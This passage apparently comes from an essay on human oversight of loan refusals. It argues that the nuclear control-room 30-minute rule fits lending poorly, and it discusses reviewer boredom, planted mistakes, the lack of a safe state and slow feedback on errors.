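The nuclear rule is difficult to apply to loan refusals mainly because it is meant for a single emergency. In a control room, the 30 minutes start when an alarm alerts the operator to a problem. The credit officer gets 300 files that look much the same, with no sign of which 12 contain a mistake. The rule protects people from having to act while they are shocked and confused, but a credit officer is more likely to be bored, and giving her 30 minutes before she must decide would not solve that. The workload limit and the planted mistakes are more useful to her than a time limit.

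Lending also has no agreed safe state. Operators can shut down a reactor, and a car can usually stop, but if an officer is unsure about an application, either approving or refusing it can do harm. Holding the letter until an officer has time is the nearest equivalent to stopping, but some applicants can't wait. The supervisor would have to decide what happens to a file when the officers run out of time, and that choice favours one group of applicants over another.

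Finally, mistakes in lending can take longer to surface. A second MAX crash within five months forced regulators to re-examine Boeing's assumptions, and an overly generous cap on a refinery operator may eventually show up in accident reports. The same mistake in lending could last for years, because a borrower who shouldn't have received a loan may take a year to default and a wrong refusal may never come to light. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay, but some of them would end up in debt because of the experiment.
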